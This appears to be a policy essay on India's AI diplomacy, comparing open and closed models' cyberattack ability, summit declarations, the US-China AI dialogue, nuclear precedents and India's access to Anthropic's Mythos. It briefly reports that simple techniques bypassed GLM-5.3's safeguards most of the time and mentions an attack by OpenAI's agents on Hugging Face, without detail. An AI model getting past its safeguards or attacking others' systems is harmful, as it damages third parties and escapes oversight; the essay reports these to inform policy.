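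The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. They had four levels of difficulty, from 18 tasks that a technically minded beginner could solve to eight that require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second was a "cyber range", a simulated company network of about 20 machines on which the model had to carry out a 32-step attack by itself. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It ran each model ten times and counted the steps completed.

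On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one five months older. On the range, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. The institute therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. V4-Pro did worse on the range, falling short of a second-tier closed model seven months older. The institute treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks and its simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the gap may be slightly smaller than it estimates.

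Epoch AI counts months in the same way on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the method to a version of that index limited to cyber skills.

| Who measured | Follower and leader | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed models, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
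| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. (Some private testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are.)

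How far an entrant trails the frontier also depends on the ability being measured. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was two points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. That same month, British and American testers gave it 32.2% for cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index in October, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the new model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three harder cyber ranges. An entrant can therefore be at the frontier for most paying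 customers while still some months behind in the abilities that worry governments.

### How close an entrant must be to count

OpenAI reacted to DeepSeek when DeepSeek's model was about four months behind o1's preview. Chinese open-weight models began to compete for valuable work in 2026, when they were about four to seven months behind. The leaders have mostly not responded to developers further behind than that. A reasonable guess is therefore that a developer has to be within six months of the leaders before they adjust to it, though this number is imprecise because it rests on a few cases, and price clearly matters too.

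Sarvam-105B was much further behind when it was released in February 2026. It scored far below GPT-OSS-120B on the Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI places GPT-OSS-120B slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. Sarvam's best model was therefore probably more than a year behind.

An open-weight release has to meet a stricter requirement to give attackers something new, because they can already use Chinese models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the British institute also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of open models. At the gaps measured in 2026, an Indian model would have to be less than about half a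 year behind the closed frontier to add much to this danger.

Developers can still take precautions. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's later results on the British ranges show how much hacking skill remained, though it might have done even better if Moonshot had kept the data.

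### Mistral and the EU AI Act

The French company Mistral AI influenced safety rules while it was still far from the frontier. In November 2023, as EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for developers of foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Mistral was then about seven months old, and its only released model had 7 billion parameters and was much weaker than GPT-4.

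The campaign partly worked. The agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models posing systemic risk, with a compute threshold far above anything Mistral had trained. It also exempted many open-weight models from some of the paperwork. Mistral was not responsible for the whole design, since the Spanish officials chairing the talks had suggested a two-tier system before the three governments objected. Mistral's potential gave France a reason to object, and the objection had influence because three of the EU's largest members made it.

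Rivals barely reacted to Mistral. In February 2024 it released Mistral Large, which in the company's own tests came second only to GPT-4, then eleven months old. OpenAI did not visibly change its plans. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, made a small investment in Mistral and began selling its models.

France hosted the next major AI summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. France had offered to host in 2023, and its diplomatic standing is enough to explain why it got the role. Mistral may have influenced how France used that role. President Macron urged people to download the company's chatbot, announced €109 billion of investment in AI and gave catastrophic risks much less attention than the earlier summits had. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, yet in 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it last on safety among the companies in its index, even though Mistral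 is based in a region that leads on safety regulation. Having a national champion seems to have made the French government more supportive of light rules, which is some evidence against the idea that a strong Indian developer would make New Delhi stricter.

### The United Arab Emirates and South Korea

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B in September 2023, when it was one of the strongest open-weight models in the world. It had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates almost the same amount, 4.0 × 10²⁴, for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. Falcon fell well short of GPT-4, and no leading developer responded to it. By 2025 developers could get much more out of the same compute, and R1 moved markets. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model might need a similar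 amount of compute. A model can matter without reaching the European compute threshold, as R1 did, though Falcon's example shows that this much compute is not enough by itself.

The US government was interested in the Emirates for reasons other than frontier models. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in April 2024, after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the US and Emirati governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would run on American chips. The Emirates got the deal without needing a frontier model because they could offer money, energy and land.

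South Korea's main contributions to safety governance also came before its model programme. It co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, opened a safety institute that November and passed its AI Basic Act in December. The act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to assess and reduce the risks. No Korean developer is known to have trained a model that large, so for now this part of the law mainly affects foreign developers.

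In August 2025, South Korea's government picked five teams to build Korean foundation models with public support, and set a goal of reaching 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped two of the teams, including Naver, whose entry had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen. The program has not visibly changed what American or Chinese developers do.

### Whether DeepSeek mattered because it was Chinese

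Much of the alarm about DeepSeek in Washington arose because it was Chinese. An equally good Indian model would not suggest that American chip controls, which mainly target China, had failed. Nor would it send Americans' data to Chinese servers or strengthen a military rival. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, says that one question for American policymakers in July 2026 was whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home. They would have less reason to consider restricting Indian ones.

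Chinese nationality alone did not alarm Washington; the model also had to be near the frontier. DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war in China in May 2024 but drew little notice in Washington. Mistral and the Emirati developers caused no alarm either, but their models were never as close to the frontier or as cheap as DeepSeek's was in January 2025, so their reception doesn't show how Washington would treat a model that close from a friendly country. No foreign developer outside China has yet released such a model.

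The commercial reaction depends much less on nationality. Customers who can save money by switching will do so whether the cheaper model comes from Hangzhou or Bengaluru. An Indian company might also win some customers that DeepSeek can't, such as suppliers to the US government. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, say it is unclear whether the federal order against DeepSeek also covers models that others have built with its help. They see the order as a further argument for open models made in America. A strong Indian model could compete for the same demand. Washington might not welcome that either, because its aims, according to Chow, include the worldwide adoption of American AI, and a cheap Indian alternative would be a rival in Africa and South-East Asia.

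The risk of misuse would also be the same, since criminals would not care where an open-weight model came from. Officials might be slower to test a friendly government's model if it alarmed them less.

### Which precedent fits India

So far, India most resembles South Korea. Both governments chose several teams, gave them subsidised computing power and asked for models that serve the national language or languages. Neither country's developers have reached the frontier. South Korea's record suggests that such a programme doesn't affect the leading developers while its models are well behind theirs.

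The comparison between South Korea and India fails in several places. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States and produces much of the memory that AI chips need, so it has leverage over the supply chain that India lacks. It also has an AI law and was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes. India has a far larger market, and American companies already respond to it. In November 2025, OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of its cheaper paid plan to win customers in one of its biggest markets, even though no Indian rival was near the frontier.

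No South Korean developer has caught up, so South Korea can't show what would happen if India did. DeepSeek is the better guide to what rivals would do, at least if the Indian model were also cheap. Mistral is the better guide to the politics, since France is also friendly with Washington and wants to depend on it less. But France could work through the EU, whose rules bind every developer that sells there, while India would have to rely on its own law and market.

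The United States has also treated India more cautiously than France. The Biden administration's short-lived chip rule let France, South Korea and 16 other allies buy freely but put India in its second tier. An Indian frontier developer would probably face less suspicion than DeepSeek and more than Mistral.

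## What India has achieved in AI diplomacy without a frontier model

India hosted an AI summit in February 2026 without having a frontier developer, as South Korea and France had done before it. It had already signed statements at several earlier meetings and co-chaired one of them. Any diplomatic influence India gained from a frontier model would add to this record.

A country's weight in negotiations is usually called its "voice", which can mean three things that don't always occur together. A *seat* is the right to attend, speak and sign. *Influence over the agenda* is the ability to get a subject discussed or to prevent its discussion. *Influence over the terms* is the ability to change what other governments or companies agree to do. Influence over the terms is hard to detect, because a government may sign a promise to do what it already planned to do.

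Hosting a summit gives a country a seat and a good deal of influence over the agenda, since the host draws up the programme and usually drafts the declaration. The host has much less influence over the terms, because if it wants many signatures it has to take out whatever a reluctant government won't accept.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain held the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss the risks of frontier models. India was one of the 28 countries that, along with the EU, endorsed its declaration. The signatories agreed that these risks called for international cooperation, and they welcomed help for developing countries in building their own AI capacity. India later championed such help, but there is no public evidence that it was responsible for that passage in the declaration.

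The summit commissioned a review of the scientific evidence, now called the International AI Safety Report, and each participating country could name an adviser. India named Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

India was not part of the most practical agreement at Bletchley. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes this agreement, in which governments and companies agreed to state-led testing of new models before release. Ten countries and the EU joined: the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

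At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same governments endorsed a leaders' declaration that called for more safety institutes and a network to connect them. Singh and colleagues list India among the notable absentees, with China, Russia, South Africa and Brazil. A day later, ministers from India and 26 other countries, along with the EU, signed a broader statement promising to work on defining when a model's risks would be severe.

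India took part in the large meetings but not in the small group that dealt with testing. Membership in that group followed American alliances more closely than skill at building models. Singapore was a member without having a frontier developer, and China was not, despite having several strong ones.

India was also a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body set up in 2020. It hosted the partnership's summit in December 2023 and chaired the partnership in 2024.

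### Co-chairing the Paris summit

Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025 with President Macron. The final statement dealt mainly with inclusion, sustainability and human rights. Modi told the meeting that governing AI also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in the Global South. India secured the right to host the next summit.

India's influence on the Paris summit's agenda is hard to determine. France ran the summit and had its own reasons for wanting to shift the focus away from catastrophic risks. India's priorities fitted well with that plan, but France would probably have done much the same with a different co-chair.

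The co-chairs also failed to persuade the United States and Britain to sign the statement. According to Singh and colleagues, Britain thought it lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that Europe's regulation could hold back innovation. Satisfying both governments would have been difficult, since Britain wanted more on governance and the United States wanted less.

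### The New Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was far larger than its predecessors, with about 600,000 visitors and delegations from more than 100 countries. India organised it around three themes, or "sutras" (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, or "chakras", on subjects such as skills, science and access to computing.

The list of endorsers grew after the summit. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's News On AIR, gives 88 countries and international organisations at the close. The text of the declaration later published by an Indian embassy (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. By the end of April, Singh and colleagues counted 92 countries and the same two organisations. The embassy's list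 includes the United States, China, Britain and pairs of enemies such as Russia and Ukraine or Iran and Israel, but not Pakistan.

Nothing in the declaration is binding. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in fewer than a thousand words. The governments only "take note of" most of the new initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising support. These initiatives include a charter on access to basic AI resources, a platform for sharing successful uses of AI and a network of scientific institutions.

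The passage of the declaration closest to safety is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and recognise the importance of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier", or anything about testing models before release, biological weapons or loss of human control.

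The preparatory work did use the word "safety". Singh and colleagues report that one of the seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons", apparently the same project as the Trusted AI Commons. Both names were changed before the governments endorsed the text. It isn't clear who asked for this, though American officials are the most likely candidates. They had dropped "safety" from the name of their own institute the previous June, and India badly wanted the American signature it had not got in Paris.

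The table uses the count of references to AI safety by Singh and colleagues.

| Summit | References to AI safety in the main declaration | Endorsers | India's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | Absent from the leaders' declaration, signed the ministers' statement |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Co-chaired and signed |
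| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Hosted and signed |

### Whether New Delhi widened the agenda or weakened safety

Supporters of the summit say India broadened a discussion that a few rich countries had dominated. Nidhi Singh, in her essay in the Carnegie India collection, argues that India showed that the states with frontier developers need not define the global discussion of AI. The list of endorsers is good evidence for this. Most of the countries on it will never train a frontier model, and whether they can afford computing power and whether chatbots work in their languages matter more to them than how frontier developers test for biological risks. A summit confined to frontier risks gives their governments little reason to attend. India also got leading developers to pledge more testing in neglected languages.

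When the series moves to Geneva in 2027, the change of direction may be easier to reverse than Singh expects. The Swiss hosts will write the next programme, and the incidents of autumn 2026 have given many governments a reason to put severe risks back on it.

Critics can point out that governments went further on safety at earlier summits. At Bletchley they named specific dangers and commissioned a scientific report, and in Seoul their ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. In New Delhi they agreed on nothing comparable, even though Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. By October, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission was calling for proper regulation and guardrails. According to Business Standard, he cited Anthropic's restricted model Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging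 Face. The New Delhi declaration contains almost nothing that would help a government deal with such events.

India was only partly responsible for the decline. References to safety had already fallen from 14 to 6 in Paris, and Britain and the United States both renamed their safety institutes in 2025. Counting words is a crude way to measure attention to safety. Britain's renamed institute still tests models for dangerous abilities, and the second International AI Safety Report came out in the same month as the summit. But the declarations' safety content did decline along with their use of the word.

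India might reply that it could not have won broad agreement otherwise. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI, so the United States would probably have refused to sign again if the declaration had included firm language on safety. Britain's signature suggests that the declaration committed its signatories to little. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it did too little on national security, yet it signed the New Delhi declaration, in which governments merely note that it is important to understand "potential security aspects" better.

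India could have produced both a broad declaration and a serious text on safety. Britain and South Korea each had two documents, a broad one for everybody and a stronger one for a smaller group. India used the same method for access to AI. Its Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI had the backing of 25 countries and international organisations, far fewer than backed the declaration. India could have offered a similar side document on testing for severe risks, which the United States could have ignored without weakening the main declaration. India did widen the agenda, as its supporters say, but its critics are also right that it gave up more on safety than it needed to.

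### India at the United Nations and in BRICS

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on non-military uses of AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to all UN members. The first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

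Ravindran, who had advised on the International AI Safety Report for India, joined the panel in February 2026. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. India can therefore count on being heard at the UN, but so can every other country in the Dialogue. The Dialogue's meeting ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Leadership at the UN does not depend on AI capability, since Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiations that set up both the panel and the Dialogue.

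In 2026 India also chairs BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. The chair rotates among members, so holding it is not a sign of strength in AI. BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, which Brazil chaired. They called for a central role for the UN and fair access to AI for developing countries. India favours both, as do Brazil and China, so India cannot take sole credit for the statement.

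Chairing BRICS gave India a chance to raise new subjects. Mithun MK, a commentator who wants India to support a verifiable pause in frontier development, complained that BRICS had missed the laboratories' warning about the need to slow down. If he is right, India either didn't raise the warning or couldn't interest the other members in it. The IT ministry's view that a pause did not concern India makes the first more likely.

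### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China held a formal meeting on AI in May 2024 and began a new series of talks in September 2026, both times with no other country present. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first of the new talks was part of a round of trade negotiations that also covered tariff cuts and plans for councils on trade and investment. A few days later President Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

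*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American and Chinese descriptions of the agreement, which are almost identical. In the American version, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the dialogue exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", or "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese version gives the same purpose but uses "AI", although the White House had announced that both sides would use the new term. The Americans expected the next exchange by November, while the Chinese expected it in November, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reports.

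Those few sentences don't limit models or require anyone to test them, and they don't settle how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other.

The November round was supposed to fill some of these gaps. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported beforehand that the US and China would share testing methods in Shenzhen and create a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

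The announced result concerned military AI instead. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

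China's account is vaguer. In the official report by the news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The report does not mention an agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese report mentions shared testing methods or a working alert channel, so the September promises may not have been carried out yet. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

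### India's objection

Shrivastava objected to the arrangement on 7 October. According to Business Standard, he believes safety regulations should come from a consultation that includes India, not from the two leading countries unilaterally. He called India "one of the leaders of Global South" and wanted other countries to take part too.

His complaint is weak if he meant the incident channel. Such a channel is useful because two governments can speak quickly and in confidence, and a third party would make both harder. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 also made other countries safer, though they had no access to it. India has similar arrangements with Pakistan. The two countries exchange lists of nuclear installations every January, and their senior officers for military operations have a direct telephone link.

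Shrivastava has a better case about rules. On 23 October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Shrivastava had warned about this. The two countries could affect India without a treaty. If they agreed on how to test a model for cyberattack skills, for example, their developers would use the method, buyers elsewhere might start to ask for it, and Indian companies would have to follow a standard that India had no part in writing.

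China has also given a more reassuring answer. When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough for global AI governance, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Both statements can be sincere if China means to settle the substance with Washington first and then bring it to the UN. In that case, India would take part in the UN talks but have little chance to change the terms.

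No other government seems to have made the same objection in public. Some may share India's concern without saying so, and others are probably glad that the two rivals are talking at all.

India also belongs to an exclusive group. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying and protecting the technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on. Asked about the declaration the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that AI was no place for "closed and exclusive small circles", the Chinese business site Yicai reported. India had made much the same complaint about Washington and Beijing.

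The San Francisco group gives India a say on supply chains. It is not a forum for AI model safety, and nothing so far suggests India shaped the group's terms.

### Which parts of India's voice needed no frontier model

India got its seat in every large forum without a frontier model, but it has missed four smaller ones: the Bletchley testing agreement, the leaders' declaration in Seoul, the founding of the network of safety institutes, and the dialogue between the United States and China. The lack of a frontier model doesn't explain the first three absences, because Singapore took part in all three without one. Its advantages were close ties to the other members and its government's early start on testing AI systems.

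A frontier model is a more plausible entry requirement for the dialogue between Washington and Beijing, since the United States and China have the best developers. But they are also each other's main military rivals and were already negotiating about trade, and either fact could explain why they talk to each other and not to India. Britain, France and Japan are also outside the dialogue.

India had considerable influence over the agenda in New Delhi because it was the host. That kind of influence is temporary, since Switzerland has taken over the summit series and the BRICS chair passes to another member after 2026.

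India has achieved least in influencing the terms that governments and AI developers accept. Its best result is probably the promise frontier developers made at its summit to test their models in more languages, which suits India well. They gave up little by making it, because they want Indian customers. No government or frontier developer is known to have accepted a limit on its AI systems because India asked for it.

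India has seldom asked others to accept obligations, however. Its November 2025 guidelines rely on voluntary measures, and the declaration it drafted for New Delhi was entirely voluntary. On military AI it has resisted new international steps. In December 2023 it was one of four countries, with Belarus, Mali and Russia, to vote against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, because it preferred to keep the subject in a smaller forum that works by consensus. Since India mostly wants others to stay free of obligations, it would secure few of them even with a frontier model. Shrivastava's demand for a part in writing safety rules is a different kind of request, but by early December 2026 India had been making it for only two months.

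## Whether a frontier model would add to India's bargaining power

Other governments might take India's demand for a part in writing safety rules more seriously if an Indian company built the kind of model the rules covered. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Negotiators pay most attention to governments that can do, or refrain from doing, whatever the talks are about.
2. A frontier developer would give the Indian government that choice.
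3. Attention to what India does would become influence over what others agree to.

A government's *bargaining power*, its ability to get better terms from others, depends on what it can offer or withhold and on how well it would manage if talks failed. A frontier model could give India something to trade or make it less dependent on others.

### Whether the premises hold

Nuclear trade offers good evidence for the first premise. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded in the mid-1970s, is an informal club of exporting countries that restrict sales of nuclear material and equipment so that buyers can't use them for weapons. France had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but the other founders wanted it in the group because French exports could undo their restrictions. At the time, France was planning to sell Pakistan a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. According to *India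 and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* (Sood, 2018), the group has never settled whether to admit only states that share its aims or every state able to export. It admitted France, and later China, because they were able to export.

A state can also get attention by controlling something that the capable states need. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but the United States has negotiated with it over AI chips because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

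The second premise is weaker. Without an AI law, the Indian government could promise restraint only where it could attach conditions to subsidised chips. A promise not to publish a model would also protect nobody if a Chinese company published an equally capable one in the same month. The US government could hold back an Indian developer by restricting its access to chips, without offering India anything in return. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) argues more generally that the AI race builds on existing power structures, and that middle powers are unlikely to become leading powers through AI.

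The third premise leaves out a step, because other governments could worry about India's model without giving India any say over theirs. They might reward India for holding back, or exempt it from a rule without changing the rule. India eventually got such an exemption because of its nuclear programme.

### What the nuclear tests bought

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The test prompted supplier countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and India lost most of its international nuclear cooperation. The consequences later spread to its space programme. In 1987 the G7 countries set up controls on missile technology that did not distinguish military rockets from civilian ones. Sood notes that in 1993 the United States imposed sanctions over Russian engines meant for India's satellite launcher, although neither Russia nor India had joined the missile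 controls.

India conducted nuclear tests again in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. The United States and others responded with new sanctions. But Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, and Jaswant Singh, India's envoy, also held talks on the tests and sanctions from 1998 to 2000 (Gonmei, 2015, *India-US Nuclear Pact*). Washington lifted most of the sanctions in 2001 and announced a plan for civilian nuclear cooperation in 2005. In September 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. No other country outside the NPT had such an exemption.

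*India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) Membership* (Bano, 2013) describes what India gave in return for its exemption. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. It also promised to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export laws and keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several other members wanted more, such as an automatic end to the exemption if India tested again. India refused, and an Indian official told The Hindu that India would "reserve the right to walk away". The threat was believable because India had managed without most nuclear trade for more than thirty years. The United States redrafted the text three times, but the objectors did not get the strong conditions they wanted.

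India therefore kept its weapons and recovered the trade it had lost by testing. This gain came 34 years after its first test, and the weapons alone don't explain it. Pakistan also tested in May 1998, asked for a similar deal and was refused. It had a much smaller economy, and its best-known nuclear scientist had sold weapons technology abroad.

India's market and its value to Washington seem to have mattered at least as much as its bombs. In Bano's account, France, Russia and Britain backed the exemption because they wanted to sell to India, while Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia went along largely to protect their companies' chances of winning Indian contracts. *Missed Opportunity* (Squassoni, 2008) attributes the group's decision to "enormous pressure" from President Bush and his administration, which wanted a closer partnership with India as China grew stronger.

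The exemption also did not give India a vote on the group's rules. China blocked India's bid to join in 2016, although India had joined the three other main export-control groups by 2018. According to an analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, India has been a de facto member since 2008 and sought formal membership mostly for prestige. Bano points out that India was already following the group's guidelines, so the members could keep that benefit without admitting India. Because India had already promised restraint, it had less to offer in exchange for membership.

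### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some Indian writers make the nuclear comparison too. In April 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, T.K. Arun, a former editor at The Economic Times, likened America's position to the one it held from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. He called on the Indian government to sponsor models at least as powerful as Mythos. In his view, the threat of mutual destruction eventually led the nuclear powers to détente and arms-reduction deals.

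But those deals were mainly between Washington and Moscow. India has had nuclear weapons for decades and has not joined any of them, partly because its arsenal is so much smaller. A good Indian model that was not among the very best might likewise leave India outside the talks between the United States and China.

According to *Implications of Artificial Intelligence on Geopolitics* in India's World, former Indian foreign secretary Shyam Saran fears that the leading powers will respond to AI's dangers with restrictions like those of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would lock in their advantage over poorer countries. This is the best nuclear argument for building a frontier model soon. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested in 1964, but India did not test until 1974. If an AI treaty drew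 a similar line between existing frontier developers and everyone else, India would gain a lot from having built a frontier model before the cutoff. No such treaty is close, though, since the American and Chinese governments have so far agreed mainly to exchange views.

Nuclear weapons also hold their value far longer than AI models do. What India learned from its 1974 nuclear test still gave it bargaining power in 2008, but a frontier model falls behind within months. India would have to keep building new frontier models to retain whatever bargaining power the first one gave it. In *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models*, Prabhu and Mathur (2026) see "no enduring national advantage in being second at the same game".

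Restraint is also harder to prove with AI than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear test shakes the ground and reactors are difficult to hide, but Saran argues that AI has few such visible signs. India could show that it had a capable model by letting others test it. But it would struggle to show that no Indian company was training a better one, and other governments will offer less in return for a promise they can't check.

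A company that publishes a frontier model's weights is more like a nuclear exporter than a nuclear-armed state, because it gives others the capability. France's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is therefore a closer precedent than India's nuclear tests. Countries trying to limit the spread of dangerous models would have a strong reason to include an Indian developer that could defeat their efforts by publishing a model's weights.

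### How India got access to Mythos

The dispute over Mythos tested how much India could get without a frontier model. Arun reports that 40 organisations had access at first, all of them American except Britain's AI Security Institute. India's IT ministry and Nasscom, the software industry's association, asked to be included. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in early June, fewer than ten of them Indian. Others came from countries such as Belgium, New Zealand and Sweden, which have no frontier developer either.

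*The AI Race* (Milind Sharma, 2026) recounts that on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the American Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreigners from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched the model off for everyone. *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (Business Standard, 2026) adds that the controls covered Mythos 5 too, and that more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions had access again within two weeks.

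In July, S. Krishnan of the IT ministry was still negotiating with the US government and Anthropic. He called American export restrictions a hurdle, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. CERT-In, India's computer security agency, had set up a "war room" where it used other AI models to search software for flaws, as practice for using Mythos.

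The IANS report puts these substitutes at 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. Ten days earlier, Krishnan had used the same figure for the share of the planned security testing that India could do with existing models, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Either way, the flaws that weaker models miss could include the most serious ones, since they may be the ones defenders don't yet know about.

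CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos by 3 November. Ministry sources said the agency would use it slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). The agency got access about seven months after the first American users, without having a model of its own to offer.

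### Whether an Indian model would have changed the terms

A calculation with invented values shows how an Indian model might have helped. Suppose full access to Mythos is worth 100 to India and the substitutes are worth 65. Suppose also that giving India access leaves the American side worse off by 20, mostly because of the risk of leaks. Access then adds 35 for India, so the joint gain is 15. If the two sides split that gain equally, India gives up 27.5 in money or concessions and ends up with 72.5.

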